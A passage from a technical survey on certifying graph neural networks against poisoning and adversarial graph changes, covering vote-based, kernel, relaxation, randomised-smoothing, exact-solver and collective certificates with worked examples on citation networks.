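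The 2026 method fills the gaps by self-training within each group. It spreads the group's few labels along edges, adds the most confident predictions of a preliminary GNN, and predicts missing edges from the group's existing ones. Each group uses only its own share of the untrusted data, so one poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote. Self-training leaks no clean predictions here because it runs on the altered graph. In the reported results, the guarantees for both labels and edges are stronger than those from plain splitting, and accuracy without an attack remains competitive.

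### Proofs about a single network

A vote certifies a group of models, so it reveals little about how one particular GNN responds to poisoned data. Two papers from 2024 instead put the training process itself inside the proof. They rely on a result about very wide neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, training with a certain loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. For two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, the predicted class of node $t$ is the sign of

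$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

where $i$ runs over the $m$ labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the label of node $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the importance that training gives it. The neural tangent kernel $Q_{ti}$ measures how much a small training step for node $i$ also moves the output for node $t$. It depends on the type of GNN and contains the effect of the links.

The values of $\alpha_i$ depend on the poisoned data, but for a support vector machine, they are optimal exactly when a known set of equations and inequalities holds. These conditions are added to the attacker's problem, which is then rewritten as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. The solver searches for the poisoned data that push $p_t$ furthest towards the other class. If $p_t$ still keeps its sign, the prediction is certified.

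*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* applies this to changes in node features. Before training, the attacker can change the features of each node in a chosen set by at most a distance $\delta$, while links and labels stay fixed. In the backdoor version, the attacker can also alter the test node after training. Altered features change the kernel in complicated ways, so the method computes only upper and lower bounds on each entry of $Q$ and may fail to certify some stable predictions.

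*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who flips training labels. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so it does not need to be bounded and the answer is exact. Either no allowed choice of flips changes the prediction, or the solver finds one that does.

Both papers cover GCNs and several other designs, but the guarantees are certain only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, they hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows, so they are weaker for a small model such as the GCN with 16 hidden units in the word-change experiments. The guarantees also take a lot of computation, because the number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of labelled nodes. Sabanayagam and colleagues put the limit at graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, and most of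 their tests used only 10 labelled nodes per class.

With so few labels, flipping even one can change predictions. On a version of Cora-ML with two classes and 20 labels, Sabanayagam and colleagues measured the share of predictions that were both correct and guaranteed not to change if an attacker flipped one label. It was 79.1% for APPNP, a GNN that spreads preliminary predictions along the links, 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another common GNN, and 22.7% for a features-only network. With four flips, the attacker could change any single prediction of any model. However, no single set of four flips could change them all, and more than 40% of predictions stayed the same for each GNN in that comparison.

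The rankings varied between datasets, but using the links helped consistently against a few flipped labels. Part of the GNNs' advantage in the figures above comes from their higher accuracy before any attack, but they also did better when the researchers counted all stable predictions, correct or not.

These results are more favourable to the idea that relations stabilise predictions, but only for small attacks. In synthetic graphs, denser links made a GCN's predictions more stable when the attacker flipped few labels but less stable when the attacker flipped many. The feature certificates showed a similar reversal at changes of about 5% of the gap between the class averages. Looser bounds on denser graphs could explain the feature result, but the label certificates are exact, so the reversal they show is a property of the (infinitely wide) models themselves.

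## Certifying the prediction for one node

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so a certificate only has to cover changes to the graph that the model classifies. This makes it possible to prove guarantees for the small networks people use, without assuming infinite width. Most of these proofs use the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over any other class within the perturbation set.

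### The smallest margin

A model gives node $v$ a score $z_{v,c}$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. If $c^*$ is the class it predicts on the original graph, the worst-case margin is

$$m_v=\min_{(X',A')\in B(X,A)}\ \min_{c\neq c^*}\Big[z_{v,c^*}(X',A')-z_{v,c}(X',A')\Big]$$

If $m_v$ is positive, the model predicts $c^*$ on every graph in the set, so the prediction is certified. If $m_v$ is negative, at least one allowed graph changes the prediction.

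Computing $m_v$ exactly is usually too slow, so many methods compute a lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, $m_v$ must be positive too. A negative bound is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive. Proving that a prediction is not robust requires finding an altered graph that changes it. Some predictions have neither kind of proof and remain undecided.

The perturbation set has to include changes to other nodes. Take the path $u$–$w$–$v$ from the section on dependence, where the output for $v$ was 0.243 in favour of biology and papers $u$, $w$ and $v$ had weights of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.42. Suppose that editing one word moves a paper's number by 0.5 towards physics, and that the attacker may edit one word per paper. An edit at $v$ lowers the margin to 0.035, so a set limited to changes at $v$ would give a certificate. A second edit, at $w$, lowers the margin to −0.135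 and changes the prediction. The certificate would be valid for edits at $v$ alone, but it would not cover this attacker.

When only features can change, the receptive field of $v$ stays the same, and the proof only has to cover the nodes inside it. Adding edges can enlarge the receptive field, as the link $a$–$d$ did in the path $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$. A proof about added edges must therefore cover every node that an allowed edge could bring within reach. If an attacker may link any two papers in Cora-ML, the proof must cover all 2,810 papers.

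### A certificate for changed words

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificate for a GNN. It covers changes to binary node features, such as whether a word appears in a paper, while the links stay fixed. The attacker may make up to $Q$ changes in total and up to $q$ at any one node. A receptive field of 30 papers with 2,879 possible words each allows more than $10^{50}$ ways to make twelve changes, which is far too many to check one by one.

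In a GCN with one hidden layer, the prediction for $v$ depends only on papers up to two steps away, which form its receptive field. The method therefore starts by keeping only these papers' rows of $X$ and the matching parts of $\hat A$. This leaves the scores for $v$ unchanged.

Next, the method bounds the input to each hidden unit. Adding or removing a word shifts this input by a known amount, which is the word's learned weight times the weight of the link that carries it. The method sorts the possible increases and adds up the $Q$ largest, with at most $q$ from any node, to get the highest value $S$ that the input can reach. The same calculation with decreases gives the lowest value $R$.

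The hidden units are the main obstacle, because each one replaces negative inputs with zero. If $R$ is at least zero, the unit simply passes on its input, and if $S$ is at most zero, it always returns zero. When the input $\hat h$ can have either sign, the method replaces the exact rule $h=\max(\hat h,0)$ with three linear conditions:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge\hat h,\qquad h\le\frac{S(\hat h-R)}{S-R}$$

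Together they allow every point in a triangle around the true curve. With $R=-1$ and $S=3$, for example, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the relaxed unit may return anything from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed network can produce every output the real one can, as well as others, so its smallest margin is a valid lower bound on the real network's smallest margin.

The method also lets each word take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this program always has an optimal solution in which every word's value is 0 or 1, so allowing fractions doesn't weaken the bound.

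Solving a linear program for every paper would still be slow. But every linear program has a dual, and any admissible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. The method can therefore skip the optimisation and insert a standard solution into the dual, which takes about as much computation as running the cut-out network once for each class. On Cora-ML, this shortcut lowered the average number of changes the method could certify by only 0.54.

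The dual solution also indicates which words an attacker should change. The method makes those changes and runs the real network on the result. If the prediction changes, the paper is provably not robust. Across three citation networks, the method left at most 30% of papers undecided at any budget.

### Training for a larger margin

The lower bound changes smoothly enough with the model's weights that training can increase it. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty whenever a paper's bound falls below a target. The target corresponds to 90% confidence in the correct class for labelled papers and 60% confidence in the currently predicted class for unlabelled papers, both under the worst allowed change. Because there is no penalty above the target, training doesn't push the model to become overconfident.

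The next table compares ordinary training with this robust training, which used a budget of twelve changes.

| Graph | Training | Certified for 12 changes | Average largest certified budget | Accuracy on unlabelled papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 67% |
| Citeseer | Robust | 76% | 18.5 | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust | 91% | 35.6 | 83% |
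| Pubmed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 86% |
| Pubmed | Robust | 63% | 47.6 | 86% |

After ordinary training, the method found a successful attack on about two thirds of the papers in Citeseer and a quarter of those in Cora-ML, with a budget of twelve changes. After robust training, it certified far more papers. Accuracy on unlabelled papers barely fell, although accuracy on Pubmed's labelled papers dropped from 99% to 90%. The paper's claim that an attack within this budget "cannot do any harm" to the robust Citeseer model is too strong, since 24% of the papers there had no certificate.

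The local limit also differed between graphs, because it was set at 1% of the vocabulary. The attacker could change about 29 words per paper in Cora-ML and 37 in Citeseer, so all twelve changes could be made to one paper. In Pubmed, which has a vocabulary of 500 words, the limit was five, so the attacker had to spread twelve changes over at least three papers.

Some of the improvement could come from memorization, since the unlabelled papers are also the test papers and the model trains on its own predictions for them. But robust training without the unlabelled papers still certified 54% on Citeseer, 74% on Cora-ML and 62% on Pubmed, so nearly all of the gain on Pubmed came from the labelled papers.

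### Edge changes and PageRank

Changing an edge is harder to analyse because it alters $\hat A$, which the model uses in every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, avoid this by choosing a GNN that uses the graph only once. An ordinary neural network first computes scores $H_u$ for each node from that node's features alone. The model then averages these scores over the graph:

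$$z_{v,c}=\sum_u\pi_v(u)\,H_{u,c}$$

The weights $\pi_v(u)$ are personalised PageRank scores. A walker starts at $v$ and, at each step, follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ or otherwise jumps back to $v$. The score $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at $u$. The experiments use $\alpha=0.85$.

Editing edges changes where the walker goes but not the scores $H$. Call $r_u=H_{u,c}-H_{u,c^*}$ the reward at node $u$, which is high if that node's own features favour the rival class $c$. The attacker wants to steer the walker towards nodes with high rewards. Each node also has a value $x_u$, the total reward that a walker who starts there can expect before jumping back, with later steps discounted by $\alpha$:

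$$x_u=r_u+\alpha\cdot\text{average of }x_w\text{ over the nodes }w\text{ that }u\text{ links to}$$

The attacker benefits from adding a link from $u$ to $w$ if $x_w$ is above the current average, and from deleting an existing link if $x_w$ is below it. Suppose $u$ links to three papers with values of 0.2, −0.4 and −0.7, which average −0.3. Adding a link to a paper with a value of 0.9 has a gain of 1.2, while deleting the link to the paper with −0.7 has a gain of 0.4. If the attacker may make only one change to $u$'s links, it chooses the addition, which raises the average to 0, while the deletion would raise it only to −0.1.

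The algorithm does this at every node at once. It computes all the values, picks the best changes at each node within that node's local budget, and then recomputes the values for the new graph. When the choices stop changing, they are optimal, and the margin on the resulting graph is the exact worst case. Every prediction is therefore either certified, if this margin is positive, or shown to be open to a successful attack, if it is negative.

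Local budgets make this possible because a change at one node never uses up the budget of another. Better links at $u$ also raise the value of every node from which the walker can reach $u$, so the best choice of links at one node never conflicts with the best choice at another.

A global budget creates such a conflict, because each link changed at one node leaves one fewer change for the rest of the graph. The value of each change also depends on the others, so the attacker can't rank them once and take the best. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that under this budget the problem includes link building, the task of choosing $k$ pages that should link to a given page so that its PageRank rises as much as possible. Link building is W[1]-hard, so under standard assumptions no exact method has a running time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the graph times a function of $k$.

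With a global budget, they therefore return to a lower bound. They write the problem as an optimisation with a counter for each edge that may change, then let the counters take fractional values, which makes it a linear program. As with the word certificate, some predictions may remain undecided.

The exact method needs about $K^2$ runs to compute certificates for all nodes in a graph with $K$ classes, and a run with 10,000 changeable edges took a few seconds. For the version with a global budget, running time grew in proportion to the number of edges. The experiments included Pubmed, which has 19,717 papers.

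The method treats links as directed, so it can change the link from $u$ to $w$ without changing the link from $w$ to $u$. In an undirected network these are the same link. A certificate still holds there, because the set of directed changes includes every undirected change that respects the local budgets. But an attack that the method finds may be impossible in the undirected network, so finding one no longer proves that the node's prediction can be changed.

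The local budgets in the experiments depended on degree: $b_v=\max(d_v-11+s,\,0)$, where $s$ is the attack strength. With $s=6$, the attacker could not change a paper's own links if it had five or fewer, as most papers in these sparse networks did. With $s=10$, the attacker could change all but one of a paper's links. Robust training at that strength increased the share of certified papers on Citeseer by about 13% and slightly raised the model's score on the test papers.

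### Certificates from random noise

The two methods above depend on the details of one type of model. Randomised smoothing works with any GNN, but its certificate covers only the smoothed model, which takes a vote over the GNN's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph. An attacker's few edits are small compared with this random noise, so they cannot change the result if one class wins by enough votes.

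For images, researchers add a little random noise to every pixel, and the picture stays recognisable. The closest equivalent for a graph is to flip every possible link with the same small probability. In Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, a 1% probability deletes about 80 links and adds about 39,400, because almost all of the 3.9 million pairs of papers have no link. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the number of added links as 78,961, which counts each pair twice. An average paper in the graph gains 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones. A lower probability would damage the graph less but hide fewer of the attacker's edits.

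They solve this by using separate probabilities, $p_-$ for deleting an existing link and $p_+$ for adding a missing one. The second row of the table applies the rates from one of their experiments to the same graph.

| Noise | Links added | Links deleted | Share of remaining links that are original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip every pair with probability 1% | 39,400 | 80 | 17% |
| Add with probability 0.002%, delete with probability 40% | 79 | 3,190 | 98% |

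The second kind of noise deletes many links, but nearly all the remaining links are real, so a GNN can still learn from them.

The proof is simplest when the noise only deletes links ($p_+=0$). Suppose the predicted class wins a share $p$ of the votes on the original graph, and the attacker adds $r$ links. With probability $p_-^r$ the noise deletes all of them, and the altered copy then looks exactly like a noisy copy of the original. The predicted class therefore keeps at least $p_-^r\,p$ of the votes, which is a majority if

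$$p_-^{\,r}\,p>\tfrac12$$

If the attacker deletes $r$ links instead, every noisy copy of the attacked graph could also have come from the original, where the noise would have deleted the same $r$ links with probability $p_-^r$. The other classes won only $1-p$ of the votes there, so they can win at most $(1-p)/p_-^r$ now. The prediction is safe if

$$\frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}}<\tfrac12$$

With $p_-=0.8$, these conditions require the following shares of the vote.

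| Links changed by the attacker | Share needed against additions | Share needed against deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 74.4% |
| 4 | Impossible | 79.5% |
| 10 | Impossible | 94.6% |

The certificate fails against four added links even if the vote was unanimous, because the noise removes all four only 41% of the time. Bojchevski and colleagues also found added links the hardest to certify against in their experiments, which they attribute to the low degree of most papers. The calculation suggests that the noise is another reason.

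A certificate against deletions can also protect against additions that have already happened. If an attacker added three links before anyone saw the graph, the clean graph is the observed one with those three links deleted. Certifying the prediction on the observed graph against three deletions therefore guarantees that the smoothed model makes the same prediction on the clean graph.

When $p_+$ is above zero, the proof must account for the noise on every pair that the attacker changed. Bojchevski and colleagues group all possible noisy graphs by how many of these pairs the noise flips. For $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions, this gives $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, however large the graph is. In an earlier method, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes. The proof then assumes the least favourable classifier that would still produce the same share of votes on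 the original graph.

That assumption is also why smoothing can handle global budgets, which made the PageRank problem hard. The bound depends only on the vote share and the number of edits, so it doesn't matter where in the graph the attacker makes them. But the bound doesn't use any knowledge of the GNN, such as the fact that distant nodes may not affect the prediction at all.

Separate rates also helped with word features, which are mostly zeros. With equal rates of 10%, the average certified budget for a GCN was about two changes in either direction. With $p_+=1\%$ and $p_-=80\%$, it was 12.65 deletions or 4.94 additions. The certificates are statistical because classifying every possible noisy graph is infeasible. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million noisy copies and a confidence level of 99%. Running the GNN on one copy gives a vote for every node, but the method still needs a million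 runs, while an ordinary prediction needs only one.

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) keep a single flip rate and prove that, for this kind of noise, no method can certify more edits without using information about the model. On Cora, the smoothed GCN was both correct and certified for 55% of test papers against five changed edges, 50% against ten and 49% against fifteen. The abstract describes these as changes anywhere in the graph, but in the experiments the attacker could change only the links of the paper being classified.

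The certified accuracy barely fell between five and fifteen changes, probably because of the noise. The default setting flips each of the target's 2,707 possible links with probability 30%, which adds about 800 random neighbours to a paper that has around four. Wang and colleagues note that at 50% the links contain no information, so the smoothed model uses only features and no edge attack can affect it. At 30%, the model is probably close to that point, and much of its robustness comes from ignoring the target's links.

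A later paper, *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, adds noise only to a random subset of nodes. This suits cases where an attacker controls some nodes but cannot change the others. The paper reports that leaving more of the data intact gives stronger guarantees while keeping accuracy high.

### Exact answers from constraint solvers

The relaxation for changed words can leave a prediction undecided, and smoothing only certifies a modified model. In 2025, Liu and colleagues presented GNNev, a verifier that gives an exact answer for an ordinary GNN. It describes the attack as a list of constraints and asks a solver whether anything satisfies them all:

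1. Each edge that the attacker may change has a yes-or-no variable, and the number of changed edges stays within the global and local budgets.
2. Each feature stays within its permitted range.
3. Every layer of the network computes its output correctly from the altered graph.
4. Some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

Any solution the solver finds is an altered graph that changes the prediction or at least produces a tie. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the prediction is certified. The answer has no sampling error and no gap between a bound and the true margin.

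GNNs can combine the neighbours' vectors by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. Earlier exact tools handled only sums and, in practice, only edge deletions. Averages are harder because changing an edge also changes the number of neighbours by which the model divides. The constraint then multiplies two unknowns, so it is no longer linear. GNNev supports all three options, and it allows added edges as long as the list of candidate edges is not too long.

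The size of the certification problem depends more on the receptive field than on the whole graph. If $N$ nodes are within reach of the target and $D$ is the combined width of all layers, including the input, the full formulation needs up to $5N^2D$ numerical variables and $N^2$ binary variables. For a two-layer network on Cora with 1,433 features, 32 hidden units and seven classes, the limit is about 18 million numerical variables if 50 papers are within reach and about 290 million if 200 are.

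To avoid building the full description where possible, GNNev starts from the last layer and gives the solver only upper and lower bounds for the values that come from earlier layers. This is a looser problem, so if it has no solution, the exact problem has none either and GNNev can stop. Otherwise, GNNev adds the constraints for the next layer back, and the solver continues from where it stopped. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so no such shortcut can be fast in every case.

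Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on Cora, Citeseer, two fraud datasets from Amazon and Yelp, and two molecule datasets. They report that it outperformed SCIP-MPNN, the most similar earlier exact tool, on node classification with sum aggregation and edge deletions, and was competitive on graph classification.

RobLight, another exact verifier from 2025, replaces the general-purpose solver with a lighter search. It repeatedly picks an undecided edge, considers the graph with and without that edge, and computes bounds on the scores in each case. If the bounds show that the prediction is safe for a group of graphs, RobLight skips that group. According to Liu and colleagues, RobLight covers only edge changes and, unlike some solvers, cannot produce a proof that a separate program could check.

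### Votes that limit each change

The voting idea from the certificates against poisoning also works after training. *AGNNCert* (2025) uses it to certify predictions against arbitrary changes, including those to edges, features and whole nodes.

One way to build such a vote is to assign each node to one of 60 groups by a fixed formula based on its identifier, then run the trained model once for each group, on a graph where only that group's nodes send their vectors to their neighbours. Every node averages what it receives. Suppose an attacker takes over an account in group 7, rewrites its features and replaces all its links. The account sends nothing in the other 59 graphs, so it can't influence the target there. The same holds for a new fake account, which also belongs to only one group.

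With 42 votes for "legitimate" and 18 for "fraudulent", eleven accounts of this kind cannot change the prediction. This holds however many links or features each account changes, whereas the other methods limit those changes with budgets. The guarantee also has no sampling error and takes 60 runs of the GNN instead of a million. It assumes that the attacker doesn't change the target's own features, because these are present in all 60 graphs.

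Like votes against poisoning, this design is weak on sparse graphs. With 60 groups, a paper in Cora-ML receives information from fewer than 0.1 neighbours per graph on average, so the certificate would again protect a model that hardly uses the links. The design is better suited to social networks, where accounts can have hundreds of links.

### When the answer ought to change

None of these methods checks whether the predicted class is still correct on the altered graphs. For the biology paper with four links, a certificate against any three added links is justified in the synthetic graph with strong features, but in the one with weak features, the same certificate proves that the model is over-robust.

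A more precise method doesn't solve this problem. An exact verifier determines whether the prediction can change, but it counts even a justified change as a failure. Robust training has a related problem because it increases the predicted class's margin on every graph in the set, including graphs where another class is correct.

Certificates seem to be most common where a constant prediction is most likely to be correct. Both 2019 methods certified more nodes in neighbourhoods where most nodes share a class. On Cora-ML, almost every paper that Zügner and Günnemann could certify for 50 or more word changes had at least 80% of its two-step neighbourhood in one predicted class. In the block model, it also takes more edge changes to change the correct class of a node surrounded by its own class.

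In principle, a solver could require the correct class to stay the same. For a new node in the block model, the log-odds are a simple sum over its links, so this requirement would be one more linear constraint. The solver would then search only for graphs where the model's prediction changes and the reference classifier's does not. A proof that none exist would rule out adversarial examples without requiring over-robustness. Nobody knows how to write that constraint for a real citation network, so whoever sets the budget has to keep the perturbation set small enough that the correct class is the same for every graph in it.

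## Certifying many nodes against one changed graph

A platform that classifies a million accounts may want to know how many of those classifications an attacker could change at once. Running a single-node certificate from the previous section on every account and counting the successes gives a valid guarantee, but it can be far too low. Counting this way assumes that the attacker can use a different altered graph against each account, although the model classifies all accounts on the same graph. A collective certificate proves how many predictions must stay the same on any single altered graph.

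### Two ways to count

Let $T$ be the set of nodes to protect, and let $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Even with perfect single-node certificates, the separate count is

$$N_{\text{sep}}=\sum_{v\in T}\ \min_{(X',A')\in B(X,A)}\mathbf 1\big[f(X',A')_v=f(X,A)_v\big]$$

The minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker picks a new graph for every node. If all predictions share one graph, the minimum belongs outside:

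$$N_{\text{shared}}=\min_{(X',A')\in B(X,A)}\ \sum_{v\in T}\mathbf 1\big[f(X',A')_v=f(X,A)_v\big]$$

The separate count never exceeds the shared one. On the single graph that changes the most predictions, each node's term is at least as large as its smallest value anywhere in $B(X,A)$. Summing this inequality over the nodes gives $N_{\text{sep}}\le N_{\text{shared}}$.

Suppose an attacker can change only one link, and that changing one particular link would change the prediction for account $u$, while changing a different link would change the prediction for account $v$. Certifying the accounts separately gives a count of zero, since each has a successful attack. But the attacker can make only one of the two changes, so at least one prediction always stays the same.

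A larger budget doesn't always remove the conflict. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out that attacking some nodes may require an edge that must be absent to attack others.

### Twelve nodes in four groups

A larger example has twelve nodes in four separate groups of three, and each node's receptive field is its own group. A single-node certificate guarantees each prediction against one change in its group but not two, and the attacker may make three changes in total.

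Separate counting certifies none of the twelve nodes, because the attacker could make two or more changes in any given node's group, and the guarantee for that node would then no longer hold.

With one shared graph, the attacker has to divide the three changes among the groups.

| Changes in the four groups | Nodes that lose their guarantee | Nodes still certified |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 |
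| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 12 |

No division breaks more than one group, so at least nine predictions stay the same whatever the attacker does.

This argument depends on the receptive fields as well as the shared graph. If we knew only that each node tolerates one change somewhere among the twelve nodes, any two changes would remove every guarantee, and the collective count would also be zero.

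### The integer program

Schuchardt and colleagues turned this reasoning into an optimisation problem, in a method first presented in 2021. They start from any existing single-node certificate, which they call the base certificate. If the attacker can make only one type of change, such as deleting words, the method uses only the smallest budget $\rho_v$ at which the base certificate for node $v$ fails. In the example, $\rho_v=2$ for every node. This one number is enough as long as a certificate that holds for a large budget also holds for every smaller one.

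The method also needs the receptive fields. Let $\psi_{vu}$ be 1 if node $u$ is in the receptive field of $v$ and 0 otherwise. Changes outside the field can't affect the prediction for $v$, so we can undo them. If the remaining changes are within the budget that the base certificate covers, the prediction for $v$ is safe, however many changes the attacker made elsewhere.

Let $b_u$ be the number of changes at node $u$, $r$ the total budget, and $t_v$ a variable that is 1 if $v$ loses its guarantee. The certified number of predictions is the solution of

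$$\min_{b,\,t}\ |T|-\sum_{v\in T}t_v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_u\psi_{vu}\,b_u\ \ge\ \rho_v\,t_v\ \text{ for all }v\in T,\qquad \sum_u b_u\le r$$

with whole numbers for $b_u$ and only 0 or 1 for $t_v$. The attacker wants as many $t_v$ as possible to equal 1. The first constraint allows this only if enough changes fall in the receptive field of $v$, and the last enforces the total budget. In the example, the solution is nine.

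Integer programs like this can take very long to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues usually relax theirs. The relaxed version lets $b_u$ be any non-negative number and $t_v$ any value between 0 and 1, so a node can lose half of its guarantee. In the example, each change in a group then removes half the guarantee of three nodes, until those guarantees are gone. Three changes remove $3\times3\times\tfrac12=4.5$ guarantees, which leaves 7.5. The relaxed attacker can do everything the real one can, so 7.5 is a valid lower bound. The true number is whole, so at least eight predictions are safe, one fewer than the nine certified by the integer program.

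If the attacker can mix several types of change, one number per node is no longer enough to describe the base certificate. Suppose a paper loses its guarantee after three deleted words, two deleted links, or one deleted word and one deleted link. The method stores these three combinations and checks whether the changes in the receptive field include any of them. It finds the combinations by starting from no changes and adding one at a time until the base certificate fails.

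Further limits on the attacker are easy to add, even if the base certificate doesn't support them. For example, one can cap $b_u$ at each node and the number of nodes that the attacker controls. If the attacker in the twelve-node example controlled one node and could change it only once, no group would receive two changes, so all twelve predictions would be safe.

The program still underestimates how robust real networks are. It counts two changes in a group against all three members, even if the edits that change one member's prediction make another's more secure. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that, with randomised smoothing as the base certificate, the unrelaxed program gives the best guarantee possible from the vote shares and receptive fields alone.

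### Gains on real networks

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the relaxed program with two-layer GNNs and compared it with separate counting. The next table gives the average certified radius, a measure of the budgets for which guarantees hold. The second row uses the 2019 certificate for changed words as the base, with at most 21 added words per paper. The other rows use randomised smoothing. Reuters and WebKB are small document networks in which each document has three links.

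| Graph and change | Separate count | Collective certificate | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deleted attributes | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 |
| Citeseer, added attributes | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.39 |
| Reuters, deleted attributes | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.11 |
| WebKB, deleted attributes | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.12 |

A radius of 351.73 doesn't mean that a typical prediction in Citeseer survives 351 deletions aimed at it. The budget covers the whole graph, which has 2,110 papers, so it amounts to about one deletion for every six papers. The average itself is

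$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r \omega(r)\,r}{\sum_r\omega(r)}$$

where $\omega(r)$ is the share of nodes that remain certified at budget $r$. Large budgets therefore contribute heavily even if few nodes remain. If a method certified all nodes up to a budget of 10 and only 1% of them from there up to 1,000, its average radius would be about 242.

Comparing budgets at a fixed share of certified nodes avoids this problem. On Cora-ML, in a test that allowed both attribute and link deletions, separate counting could certify half of the nodes against at most 6 attribute deletions, while the collective certificate could do so against up to 39. This improvement is still large, but much smaller than the ratio of almost fifty between the two average radii for attribute deletions on Citeseer.

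The choice of method also affected which graph looked most robust. Of the three citation networks, Cora-ML had the highest certified shares under separate counting, and Pubmed had the highest under the collective certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to the graphs' structure. The collective certificate depends on how much the receptive fields overlap, which separate counting ignores.

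Limiting the changes at each node also raised the share of nodes that could be certified. When the attacker could delete up to 1,000 links in Cora-ML, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled that share.

The collective step adds little computation on small graphs. For a single type of change, it took 2.0 seconds on Cora-ML but 336 seconds on Pubmed, so the paper's general statement that this takes at most a few seconds is too optimistic. With attribute and link deletions together, it averaged 107 seconds on Cora-ML. The step needs base certificates computed beforehand, but it can reuse them for every budget.

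The exact integer program is practical only for tiny budgets. On one smoothed GCN, its running time for attribute deletions rose from 0.35 seconds to 94 hours as the budget grew, so the comparison with the relaxation covered only budgets of at most 12. In that range, the relaxation lost at most about four percentage points. The gap seemed to grow slightly with the budget, and its size at budgets in the hundreds is unknown.

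### When the attacker can add edges

The gain depends on the attacker being unable to enlarge receptive fields. The indicator $\psi_{vu}$ must be 1 if $u$ can influence $v$ in any allowed graph, not only in the original. If the attacker can only change features or delete links, the original graph already contains every possible influence. But if the attacker can link any two nodes, any node could become a neighbour of any other, so all the indicators equal 1.

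The constraint for each node then counts every change in the graph, and the program gives the same answer as separate counting. In the twelve-node example, the collective count drops from nine to zero, even if each base certificate still tolerates one change.

The loss comes from the certificate and not necessarily from the model. A single added link joins at most two of the four groups. But the indicators must allow for every link the attacker might have added, so the program treats each change as if it reached all twelve nodes.

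Restricting where links can appear recovers some of the gain. Suppose the attacker can add links only within groups or between the first two groups. The first two groups then act as one group of six, and two changes there break all six guarantees. The remaining change can't break another group's guarantees, so six predictions are still certified. A platform could justify such a restriction if, for example, accounts in different countries couldn't connect.

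Schuchardt and colleagues describe edge additions as inherently harder to handle and less relevant in practice. The evidence on attacks doesn't support the claim that they are less relevant. Most of Nettack's link changes were additions, and a fraudster can often create a link more easily than remove someone else's.

### Injected nodes

Fake nodes always arrive with new links, so assuming fixed receptive fields doesn't work for them either. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) solved part of this problem by capping the number of links per fake node, while still letting those links go anywhere.

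Their smoothed model votes over many copies of the graph, each with random links and random nodes deleted. A message from a fake node gets through one step only if both the link and the node survive, which happens with probability $\alpha$. The proof assumes the worst: a single message from any fake node is enough to change the vote of that copy. For a two-layer GNN, the probability that node $v$ receives at least one such message is at most

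$$1-(1-\alpha)^{n_1}(1-\alpha^2)^{n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of one-step and two-step routes from fake nodes to $v$. The prediction is safe if this bound is below half the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes. A linear program then spreads the fake nodes' links so that as many nodes as possible fail the test.

In one experiment on Citeseer, the noise deleted each link with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8, so $\alpha=0.1\times0.2=0.02$. If the vote was unanimous, the bound reaches one half after 35 direct links from fake nodes. An attacker with 140 fake nodes can attach them all to any one target, so no target can be certified separately. But with four links each, the fake nodes have only 560 links in total, enough to attach 35 to each of 16 targets.

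This rough calculation, which ignores two-step routes, would leave 84 of 100 targets certified. Lai and colleagues report 81.2% for the same setting, compared with 0.0% for separate counting. In their abstract, they describe 140 fake nodes as 5% of the graph, which is true of Cora-ML, but 140 nodes is closer to 7% of Citeseer.

Separate counting did better against small attacks. With 20 fake nodes, it certified all the targets, while the collective method certified 97.0%. The relaxation explains at least part of the difference. Both methods use the same smoothed model, so one can run both and keep the higher number with almost no extra computation. For 140 fake nodes, the linear program took about a minute.

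The heavy noise limits how useful these guarantees are. With $\alpha=0.02$, a paper in Citeseer receives messages from an average of about 0.07 real neighbours per noisy copy. Lai and colleagues excluded noise levels at which the smoothed model was less accurate than a network that ignores links, which needs no certificate against fake nodes.

### Nodes that matter a little

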